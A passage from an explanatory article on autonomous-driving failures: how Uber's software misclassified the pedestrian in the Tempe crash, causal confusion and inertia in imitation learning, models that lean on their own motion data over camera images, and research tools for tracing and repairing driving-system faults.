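| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

When the radar first detected her, the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Gentle braking, at less than 2 m/s², would have stopped it in time. But the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

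The software's design explains why. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its label. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her past positions. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software expected her to move along the road, but she was walking across it.

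The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from her speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, and it never labelled her one. Labels that change back and forth like this suggest that their scores were nearly equal, as in the side-road example. Each change also erased the evidence that would have improved the next prediction.

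At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in an emergency. During that second, the software could check that the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, although the software did not alert the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres.

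The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake at those limits just to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The earlier errors probably did more harm than the one-second delay, though the delay is the most startling part of this account. By the NTSB's figures, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and increased its braking no faster than 5 m/s³. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. To avoid her altogether, the car would have had to predict her path sooner.

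Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. It then simulated the crash with the new version, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the collision. Since Uber ran the simulation itself, after it knew what had gone wrong, this is better evidence about the cause than about how the car would handle the next unusual pedestrian. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, avoided her in 17 of 20 simulated variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. (Volvo assumed ideal sensors.)

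The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An onlooker could not have seen any of the relabelling. The car had begun slowing for a right turn at the next junction, and its speed fell by about 4 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before the impact, so an onlooker might have thought that it had detected the woman.

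### What people expect of a car

People judge what a driver has understood by how the car moves, and with human drivers this usually works. Someone who stops for a pedestrian has almost certainly recognised a person, and would recognise the same person with a bicycle. A learned system may have stopped for some other reason, such as a shortcut from its training data, so stopping for one pedestrian is weaker evidence that it will stop for the next.

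Uber's operators had often seen the software succeed. The company's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the operator in the crash had completed it 73 times with the software driving. On the trip that ended in the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB described this as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that seldom needs them. It concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching.

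Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. This doesn't prove that they overrated the software, since people also use phones in cars with no automation. But a supervisor learns little about a rare combination of labels and paths from dozens of uneventful laps, which also make watching the road feel pointless.

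Errors can also look arbitrary because a driving system may handle complex scenes better than simple ones, the opposite of what people naturally expect. Priyadershi and Frtunikj ranked types of scene by complexity and measured how much noise Alpamayo R1 tolerated in each before its average error grew by 15%. Even at the strongest noise, the increase stayed within that limit for intersections and stop signals, the two most complex types, but it exceeded the limit for keeping to a lane and following another vehicle. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a traffic light has high contrast and remains visible through noise, while following a car requires continuous estimates of distance.

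Expressing the increase in error as a percentage makes the complex scenes look less affected. With clean images, the model's error was 2.47 metres at stop signals and 1.31 metres in lane keeping, so a 15% increase adds almost twice as many metres at stop signals. The confidence intervals also overlap. When the explanation changed at a stop signal, 11.8% of the shifts fell into the two largest bands, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping, probably because confusing "stop" with "proceed" alters the whole plan. These results therefore don't show that easy scenes are harder for the model. But the human ranking of difficulty predicts its errors poorly, which is enough to make a failure on a plain stretch of road look inexplicable.

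### The errors that get filmed

Few people film a robotaxi that stops normally at a red light. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and makes one bizarre stop every 10,000 miles, and bystanders film one in twenty of those stops. That produces ten new videos a week of bizarre stops and practically none of the millions of ordinary manoeuvres. If the company halves the error rate while doubling the fleet's mileage, there are still ten videos a week, and viewers see no improvement. (These figures are invented.)

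People are also more likely to film strange failures than ordinary bad ones. Someone who knows only about the Tempe crash would get the wrong idea of what usually happened to Uber's test cars. Uber's records, as reported by the NTSB, list 37 other crashes and incidents while the cars were driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. Passing pedestrians vandalised two stationary cars. In one of the remaining two incidents, the car struck a bent bollard. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

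Selection can also make a system look more reliable than it is, because companies choose which demonstrations to publish. Videos of a hundred smooth rides or ten strange stops can show that a behaviour occurs, but estimating how often it occurs requires the total number of miles or manoeuvres from which the videos were selected.

### Don't human errors look arbitrary as well?

Human drivers also do baffling things, such as pressing the wrong pedal or pulling out in front of a motorcycle they looked straight at. The Tempe crash involved two human errors that seem odd. The operator, whose job was to watch the road, looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The pedestrian walked in front of an approaching car whose headlights she could have seen. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, but the NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged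 its speed or assumed that it would brake.

These errors look more arbitrary than human ones in good part because their causes are less familiar. Most people accept "she was distracted" as an explanation, although it doesn't explain why the operator looked down at that moment and not ten seconds later. "The label changed and the software discarded the history" is more exact, but few bystanders would think of it. That an error looks arbitrary is therefore poor evidence that it has no traceable cause, or that a human driver would have been safer.

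Some difference remains despite this objection. People know roughly when to be wary of human drivers, such as late at night or when a driver is holding a phone, but they have few such cues for software. Copies of the software also share the same weaknesses. The rest of Uber's XC90 fleet was running the same system that night, so another car given the same sensor data would have been just as likely to lose track of which way the woman was walking. This error would have remained in every car until Uber changed the code, whereas a distracted driver may well pay attention on the next trip.

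## What do driving models learn that their makers did not intend?

The Tempe crash happened partly because Uber's programmers had written a rule that discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed. They could find that rule and change it. Imitation learning can produce equally harmful behavior that nobody programmed, because any shortcut that matches what the recorded drivers did scores well in training.

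### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the dashboard is masked in the second network's camera images. The first network can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, this network learns to brake when the light is on. The second network can't see the light, so it learns to brake for a pedestrian ahead.

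Both networks do well on the recordings, but only the second can drive. Nothing prompts the first to start braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. This mistake is an example of causal confusion, in which a model treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. Testing on recordings held out from training doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together there too. It appears only when the model is driving and its own decisions determine whether the light comes on.

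The brake light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues ran versions of it on simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move as a small symbol on the screen. A network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but played worse. For driving, they cite earlier results by Wang and colleagues from Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions fitted unseen recordings better than a model without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When the two models drove, the one that received past positions averaged 6.49 collisions and the other 3.38, though the margins were wide (±5.72 and ±2.55).

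### Repeating the last action

Giving a model the car's past positions can do harm because they reveal what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. The model can therefore score well by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

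Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, and the training data include ten moments from each second. A model that has learned "if stationary, remain stationary" would be right in 299 of those 300 moments, but it would never drive off.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports this "inertia problem" in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The model received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned from a program that had access to the position of everything in the simulated town. The paper attributes a failure to inertia when a run timed out after the car had stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least eight seconds.

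As the training set grew from 2 hours to 100, inertia caused a rising percentage of failures, and the model trained on 10 hours drove best in most test conditions. Codevilla and colleagues explain that most extra driving repeats a few common behaviours, so the variety in the data grows too slowly. All of their data came from a single town with under 3 km of road, so 100 hours there contain far less variety than 100 hours on real streets. The result therefore doesn't show that a company with millions of hours of recordings has too many.

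### How much do current models use their cameras?

Those results are from 2019, and the models were far smaller than today's. Larger models still have the problem, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. In recent models, the input most like the brake light is the car's own speed and recent motion. A car doing 50 km/h will usually still be doing about 50 km/h a second later, whatever is in front of it.

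Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed how well a model can perform with this input alone. They trained a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command, but no images, and compared it on nuScenes with UniAD and VAD, two leading end-to-end systems of the time. The errors below are average distances from the human driver's path, up to three seconds ahead.

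| Model and inputs | Error | Plans that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% |
| VAD, cameras blanked | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |

Blanking VAD's cameras reduced its object detection score to zero but added only 9 centimetres to its planning error. Halving the speed it received, with the cameras working normally, added almost 3 metres. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the test, because the car is driving straight on in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing as before is nearly always close to right. When they counted plans that crossed the edge of the road, the rate was 2.93% for the network without cameras and 1.59% for UniAD.

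Vision-language-action models can also learn to predict a car's path largely from its past motion, with little use of the camera image. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a model with 3 billion parameters that receives a front camera image and three seconds of the car's motion as text. Without the image, its open-loop error rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In closed-loop simulations of dangerous situations, removing the image lowered its safety score by 14.6%, and discarding most of the image's detail lowered it by 31.5%.

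He and colleagues conclude that interactive driving depends on vision more than open-loop scores suggest. This seems right, but their model used its camera badly even when the image was intact. It collided in 76.6% of the scenarios with an intact image and in 79.3% with no image. Its score even rose by 8% when the researchers shuffled the image information in blocks, which they think may have made it drive more cautiously. Because these results come from a single model that used its camera so poorly, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

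How much a model relies on motion data also depends on its design. *PixelPilot* (2026) reports that Impromptu-VLA and another model, OmniDrive, have lower errors with motion data alone than with images alone. The paper's own model, which plans within the image and then converts the plan to three dimensions, has a lower error with images alone (0.71 metres) than with motion data alone (0.90 metres). These are open-loop results, so they show that the model can plan from images but not that it would brake in time.

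The best evidence about braking comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studied NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The study first removed the model's inputs one at a time. In 120 recorded clips of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the car's motion history had about 12 times as much effect as blanking the cameras on how far ahead the model planned to drive. For steering, the cameras mattered much more. The factor of 12 is less worrying than it sounds, because any sensible plan has to start from the car's current speed, and the model was not trained to work without that input.

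Their obstacle tests in CARLA, which are harder to dismiss, used pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. Of the trajectories Alpamayo 1.5 planned, 58.1% led into the obstacle, although its internal image data was enough to tell the paired scenes apart almost perfectly.

Cercola and colleagues then repeated the test in closed loop, placing a stopped vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car in 24 simulated reconstructions of real drives. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. At the relevant moments, the car could still have stopped with a gentle deceleration of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

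A model might ignore a vehicle pasted into a scene, so the researchers also took a car that was already driving ahead in the recording and made it stop. In the 24 scenes where avoiding the car required braking, the model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its normal run but still hit the car in 13. The tests show that the model can have the necessary information about an obstacle while its own speed still largely determines its plan. All these obstacles were simulated, and the tests do not estimate how often a real car would make this mistake.

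### Why small errors grow

The recordings seldom contain mistakes, so a model that steers slightly wrong enters a situation that is a little less familiar. There it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in its training data.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a model picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations from the expert's recordings, that it makes $T$ decisions in a row, and that a bad moment costs at most 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

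$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most about $\varepsilon$. A mistake at the first step can spoil all $T$ steps, a mistake at the second can spoil $T-1$, and so on. Multiplying each of these counts by $\varepsilon$ and adding them up gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$.

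If mistakes are recoverable, the limit is much lower:

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is a small constant when the expert can recover within a few steps. In this second formula, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the model itself gets into, so a model benefits only if it can drive well from the bad positions it creates.

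If a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong, then $T = 100$ over ten seconds. The first formula allows an extra cost of $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, equivalent to ten completely bad steps. With $u = 1$, the second allows only $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Over twenty seconds, the figures are 40 and 0.2. After 100 seconds, the first reaches 1,000, the cost of getting every step wrong, so it is no longer a useful limit.

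The squared figure is a worst case. Mathematicians can construct problems that reach it, but errors in ordinary driving are easier to correct. For example, recordings of human driving include many cases where a car was 10 centimetres off the centre of its lane and the driver corrected it.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that a model trained on recordings alone can achieve linear growth in the worst case if it uses logarithmic loss as its measure of error. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which human drivers don't. For experts whose behaviour varies, Foster and colleagues find that squared growth can be unavoidable without further conditions.

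*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a more pessimistic result for actions such as steering, which can take any value within a range. It constructs systems in which a simple imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances die away if left alone. The argument uses two systems that need different corrections but that the demonstrations do not distinguish well enough. An imitator that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

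They also find that sufficiently varied demonstrations help avoid this, as does having the model commit to several actions at a time or generate its actions with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan step by step. But Alpamayo 1.5 generates its trajectories by a related method, flow matching, and still drove into stopped cars, so a better way of producing trajectories evidently doesn't stop a model from relying on the wrong input.

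### Situations missing from the recordings

Recordings rarely show a driver approaching a stopped car too fast, because good drivers have usually slowed down or changed lanes by then. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments in which the car was still moving at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path, and found only a handful of frames. The data therefore contain the fewest examples of the situations in which a mistake would be most dangerous, and recording more good drivers adds few.

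Developers can search for rare cases instead. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that collecting and labelling real examples of one kind of failure often takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. In its automated system, a vision-language model describes what went wrong in a failed plan, a video generator produces new labelled scenes of that kind, and the driving model trains on the old and new data together.

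Ma and colleagues report that this corrected 62.5% of failure cases on nuScenes and 49.8% on a harder private dataset. The rate of colliding plans fell from 0.31% to 0.19% in a version of UniAD, but only from 0.22% to 0.20% in a version of VAD. These were again open-loop results, which don't measure whether the corrected models would recover from their own mistakes.

New training material can also reduce failures in some scenes while increasing them in others, because the same parameters produce the model's behaviour in every scene. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained one of their models to recognise the road layout as well as plan. Collisions in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78% of plans, but collisions while driving straight on rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Since most of the test was straight driving, the overall collision rate rose.

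Retraining a model, even on identical data, can change which errors it makes. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of their model that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One copy often ran into other vehicles, while the other crashed less but tended to stop when nothing threatened it and ran out of time more often. So if a retrained model passes a scene that it used to fail, the new data may have fixed the problem, or retraining may just have given the model different weaknesses. Training several copies with and without the new data would help show which happened, but would take several times as much computation.

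### Remedies

The most direct remedy for compounding errors is to show the model how to recover. Ross and colleagues introduced a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model learns from the expert's recordings and then drives. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the model reached, developers add those answers to the data, and the model trains again. After enough rounds, the extra cost grows with $uT\varepsilon$, which in the earlier example means 0.1 instead of a possible 10.

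Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where it beat earlier methods. Using it on real roads would require letting a partly trained car get into dangerous situations. An easier method is to add small disturbances to the expert's steering during recording, so that the data include the expert's corrections. Codevilla and colleagues did this, but their model still had the inertia problem.

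Removing a misleading input can work well. In Grand Theft Auto V, the model without past positions had about half as many collisions as the model with them. But a driving model needs some information about its speed to know whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the image-processing part to estimate speed from the picture, which pushed it to use cues such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of successful trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, barely changed in normal traffic (54% to 56%), and rose from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

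Other developers hide inputs during training only. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes two planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose training masks the car's own motion or removes the vehicle ahead, so that the planner cannot lean on them. Leaving out the speed altogether is no guarantee of safety. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, a model that receives video but no separate speed input. It collided at the same rate as Alpamayo 1.5 on the same scenes, and left the drivable area in most runs. (The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the speed input itself.)

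In principle, reinforcement learning in a simulator deals with both causal confusion and compounding errors. The training is closed-loop, so a model that waits for its own brake light before braking crashes and loses reward. The outcome depends heavily on the reward. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a driving model trained with the full reward, which includes judgements from a vision-language model, completed 57% of its test routes. It completed 40% when trained without the step that combines the reward's parts. The 40% figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison doesn't measure the gain over imitation learning.

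A poorly chosen reward may even make a model worse at identifying causes and effects. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car's behaviour and what would happen if those objects changed. It compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Driving training had lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points, most in Alpamayo 1.5. Driving models were also more likely to mistake a conspicuous but irrelevant object, such as a parked van, for a cause.

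Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to the rewards used in later training. Rewards that tied the model's reasoning to recorded trajectories went with the largest losses, and rewards that graded its answers separately with the smallest. Four pairs of models are not many to base this on. The test also counted unreadable answers as wrong, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9% where random guessing would get 45.8%, so part of its drop may come from the way it answers. (Whether such answers have anything to do with how a model drives is a different matter.)

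Engineers can also correct a trajectory while the model is generating it. Cercola and colleagues did this with Alpamayo 1.5, without retraining it, by adding a penalty for trajectories that went past a safe stopping point. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none, and the calculation added only 3.8 milliseconds to each plan. However, the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and kept the penalty on throughout.

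When the researchers estimated the position from the model's own image data instead, the method still worked at new locations in CARLA, where the share of trajectories that hit the obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. It did not work in the simulator with reconstructed real drives. Even after they adjusted it to the new images, it was better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a car using this version might brake for traffic that was moving normally.

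UniAD's developers had already run into a similar trade-off with a step that adjusts the finished trajectory to keep it away from other road users, but doesn't account for where the road ends. According to Li and colleagues, the step lowered the share of plans that collided from 0.62% to 0.51%, while the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

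## Can engineers trace a failure to its cause?

Because a repair can replace one failure with another, engineers try to find the cause before they change the system. They replay the log, rebuild the scene in a simulator, and change one factor at a time until the failure disappears. Then they repair the faulty part and rerun the tests. This often works in a modular system, although every step can mislead them. An end-to-end system has no separate parts to trace a failure to, so some researchers look for causes inside the network.

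### Replaying the log

The simplest replay feeds the recorded sensor data back into the same software. If the software makes the same mistake, an engineer can pause it there and inspect each part's output. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 method by Minnerup and colleagues that also saves the software's internal state at the moment of failure, so that a developer can reload it and step through the code line by line. Both methods depend on what data the car stored.

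Engineers may be unable to reproduce a mistake even with a good log. Shaw and colleagues point out that a driving system's behaviour can depend on the order and timing of its inputs, and on how the operating system schedules parallel tasks. If two options are nearly tied, a message that arrives a few milliseconds late may change the plan. Models that generate trajectories from random noise add another source of variation, unless the log includes the random numbers.

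A recording also shows only what the sensors detected from where the car really was. Suppose an engineer replays the kerb scene with new software that brakes earlier, at 6 m/s². After one second of braking, the car should be 3 metres behind its recorded position, but the camera images still come from that position, so the woman appears too close. The replay can show when the new software's commands first differ from the original software's, but it becomes less and less reliable after that.

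### Rebuilding the scene

To find out what would have happened next, engineers need a simulator that can produce new images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts real recordings into scenes that run in CARLA and renders them with Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a very large number of small, blurry blobs of colour that a computer can draw from other viewpoints. But as *FlowSim* (2026) explains, developers fit such reconstructions to the path the car recorded, so the simulator has to extrapolate as soon as the car leaves that path. This is a problem for diagnosis, because engineers usually want to see what happens if the car drives differently.

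*DecoupleGS* (2026) measures how much rendered images alone can alter a plan by comparing UniAD's plans on real images with its plans on the same scenes rendered by four simulators. The average error was 0.76 metres with real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres with rendered ones. The minimum time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds to between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds. The simulator that did best is the one that *DecoupleGS* introduces. If a car crashes in a rebuilt scene, an engineer should therefore check that the real images lead to the same plan before treating the crash as a reproduction.

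Better images would not remove every difference between simulated and real-world tests. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found persistent differences in both perception and actuation, meaning how a vehicle carries out steering and braking commands. The software on an engineer's workstation may also differ slightly from the software in the car. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that models may behave differently after developers convert them to run on a vehicle's more limited computer.

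The people in the scene are even harder to reconstruct. Suppose a robotaxi pulls out in front of a van, and the van's driver brakes hard and is hit from behind. An engineer reruns the scene with the robotaxi waiting at the junction. If the simulator replays the van's recorded movement, the van brakes for no reason. If it replaces the driver with a simulated one, the result depends partly on how alert the engineer assumes that driver is. Such assumptions hardly affect a claim about what the robotaxi would have planned in the next half second, but they may almost entirely determine a claim about who would have hit whom five seconds later.

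### Changing one thing at a time

Once the failure recurs in simulation, engineers can look for what it depends on. Shaw and colleagues describe a method by Arcaini and colleagues (2022) that removes the other vehicles one by one and reruns the scene each time. If the failure still occurs without a vehicle, that vehicle stays out. The vehicles left at the end are the ones the failure requires.

In a modular system, engineers can do the same with the messages between the parts. They might give the planner the woman's true position in place of the tracker's estimate. If the car then stops, the problem lies in detection or tracking, and if it still doesn't, they should examine the later parts.

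Changing one thing at a time works well when the failure needed every one of its causes. In the Cruise crash, for example, correcting either the collision side or the lane edge would apparently have prevented the dragging, so an engineer using this test would identify both. But suppose that a tracker loses a stopped lorry and that the planner also has a rule to ignore stationary objects. Either fault alone is enough to cause a crash, so the car still crashes after the engineer corrects one of them, and the engineer would miss both. The engineer would have to try combinations, and 20 possible factors make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

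The answer also depends on what the engineer counts as the failure. Without Uber's one-second braking delay, the car in the Tempe crash would still have hit the woman, but more slowly. A test that records only whether there was a collision would therefore not identify the delay as a cause.

With an end-to-end system, engineers can still vary the inputs, for example by erasing a parked van from the images or altering the speed reading. Cercola and colleagues did this by comparing Alpamayo 1.5's plans with and without an obstacle in the road. Such a test can show that the obstacle had too little influence on the plan, but not where the influence was lost, because the system has no tracker whose estimate an engineer could replace with the correct one.

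### Finding the faulty code

Programmers often locate a bug by comparing the code that runs in failed tests with the code that runs in successful ones. Shaw and colleagues explain why this seldom helps with driving software. Most modules run on every drive, so the two sets of code are nearly the same. The program also doesn't crash at the faulty line when the car misses a turn. A small error in an early module may become visible only several modules later.

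There is surprisingly little research on tracing a driving system's failure to its cause. Shaw and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2015 and February 2025, got 6,641 results, and screened the 2,000 the database ranked most relevant. Only 15 were about debugging driving systems, and two of those catalogue past bugs without proposing a method. The study covers only modular systems, because many debugging techniques need access to the modules. Shaw and colleagues describe debugging an end-to-end system as mostly ordinary neural network analysis.

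*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, HINT, and illustrates the problem with a real bug in Apollo, an open-source modular system from the Chinese company Baidu. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. A filter had thrown out valid forecasts for nearby vehicles, so the prediction module wrongly forecast that the other vehicle might get in the way. The fix added a condition to one function in a module with more than 29,000 lines of code.

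HINT starts from the recording of a failed drive and works in two stages. In the first, it lines up the outputs of all the modules in time, finds the moments when the car broke a rule, and uses a language model to describe the scene. AI agents then propose which module was at fault and check against the recording whether that module's output makes sense given its inputs and the map, and whether it fits what the later modules did. These checks are meant to distinguish the module that made the error from those that passed it on.

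In the second stage, one agent uses the design documents, but not the code, to infer what each step in the suspect module should do. Another infers what the code does without seeing the documents. HINT then ranks the functions by how much the two descriptions differ.

Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 faults they had inserted into Apollo and on nine historical bugs. HINT identified the right module for eight of the historical bugs. Its five top-ranked classes (units of code that group related functions) included the right one for seven of the historical bugs, which is the 77.8% in the paper's abstract, and for 42 of the inserted faults. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had the right class in its top five for five of the historical bugs and 18 of the inserted faults. HINT's top-ranked class was right for four of the historical bugs according to one table and for two according to another,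 apparently with the same version of the tool.

The faults tested are also ones that suit the method. Each case has one known fault, in prediction, planning or control but never in perception, and the failure follows within five seconds. The inserted faults are mistakes such as reversed conditions and wrong thresholds, which a comparison with the design documents can expose. A detector that has learned to ignore pedestrians with bicycles has no such mistake in its code.

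In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) worked with real incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Their system works from a short staff report and a single recording, without rerunning anything in simulation. Conventional software first picks out unusual signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five AI analysts then search for the cause separately. If the report suggests a cause, only one analyst receives that suggestion, so that it doesn't mislead the others.

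In one of the 12 test incidents, a truck was supposed to treat a ramp as a forbidden drop. It stopped at the edge, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off and hid the edge. The reporter had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. One analyst that had not received this theory found the actual cause. A single AI agent that had received the theory followed it in all three of its answers.

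In 10 of the 12 incidents, the system's top three hypotheses included a file that the eventual fix changed, compared with 8 for the single agent. That difference could be chance. The system cost about nine times as much as the single agent, but still under $9 per incident.

A diagnosis system can find the right file without finding the cause. Two Volvo engineers who knew the real fixes judged the system's explanations. In three cases, the system named the right file or module but neither engineer accepted its explanation. The engineers also differed from each other: one accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in nine cases, the other in only four. This suggests that a success rate for automated diagnosis depends heavily on who does the judging, even when the judges are specialists who know the answer.

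Seegers and colleagues also warn that a cause can be missing from the timeline if it leaves no anomaly, as when a value is wrong but within its normal range. Learned parts can easily fail this way, because a confident but false forecast looks like any other.

Neither tool works unchanged on end-to-end systems. HINT needs module boundaries, and Zheng and colleagues describe end-to-end driving as a different setting. The Volvo system could still assemble a timeline of what an end-to-end car did. But it is designed to trace a failure to a location in the code, and the code of an end-to-end network is mostly generic arithmetic that would be much the same in a model that drove well.

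### Repairing and retesting

Repairs to modular systems are often large. Shaw and colleagues cite an average of 104 changed lines per implementation error. They also warn that automatic repair can fit the code too closely to its tests, which causes new faults elsewhere.

Random variation makes it easy to declare success too early. Simulators can give different results when they run the same scene twice, a problem that *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) calls flakiness. Suppose that a fault causes a crash in a fraction $p$ of runs and that the repair does nothing. The chance of $n$ runs without a crash is then

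$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each run has a probability $p = 0.3$ of failing, the chance of three clean runs in a row is 34%. The chance falls below 5% only with nine or more.

Engineers usually repair a learned part by training it further. Ma and colleagues counted the side effects of doing this with CorrectAD, their retraining system. Before retraining, the driving model UniAD had 22 failures on the nuScenes validation scenes.

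| Round of retraining | Failures left over from the round before | New failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Across the three rounds, retraining removed 16 failures and added or brought back 8. The total fell by 36%, which doesn't support the headline claim that CorrectAD corrects 62.5% of failures. Ten of the 16 failures from the second round (62.5%) remained after the third, so the headline figure may be the share that remained, reported by mistake as the share corrected.

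CorrectAD also retrains the model without revealing much about the cause of the failure. A vision-language model receives the camera images with the driving model's outputs drawn on them, and attributes the failure to the foreground, the background or the weather. In one published example, its explanation is that a slippery road reduced the tyres' grip. But Ma and colleagues counted a failure whenever a planned path came too close to something in the recording, so tyre grip cannot have contributed.

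### Saliency maps

To find out what happened inside the network, engineers often begin with a saliency map. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. In the kerb scene, the map might highlight the woman. An engineer would learn that those pixels influenced the plan, but not whether the network had recognised a pedestrian or had merely responded to something tall beside the road. If it had only responded to something tall, it might respond wrongly to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

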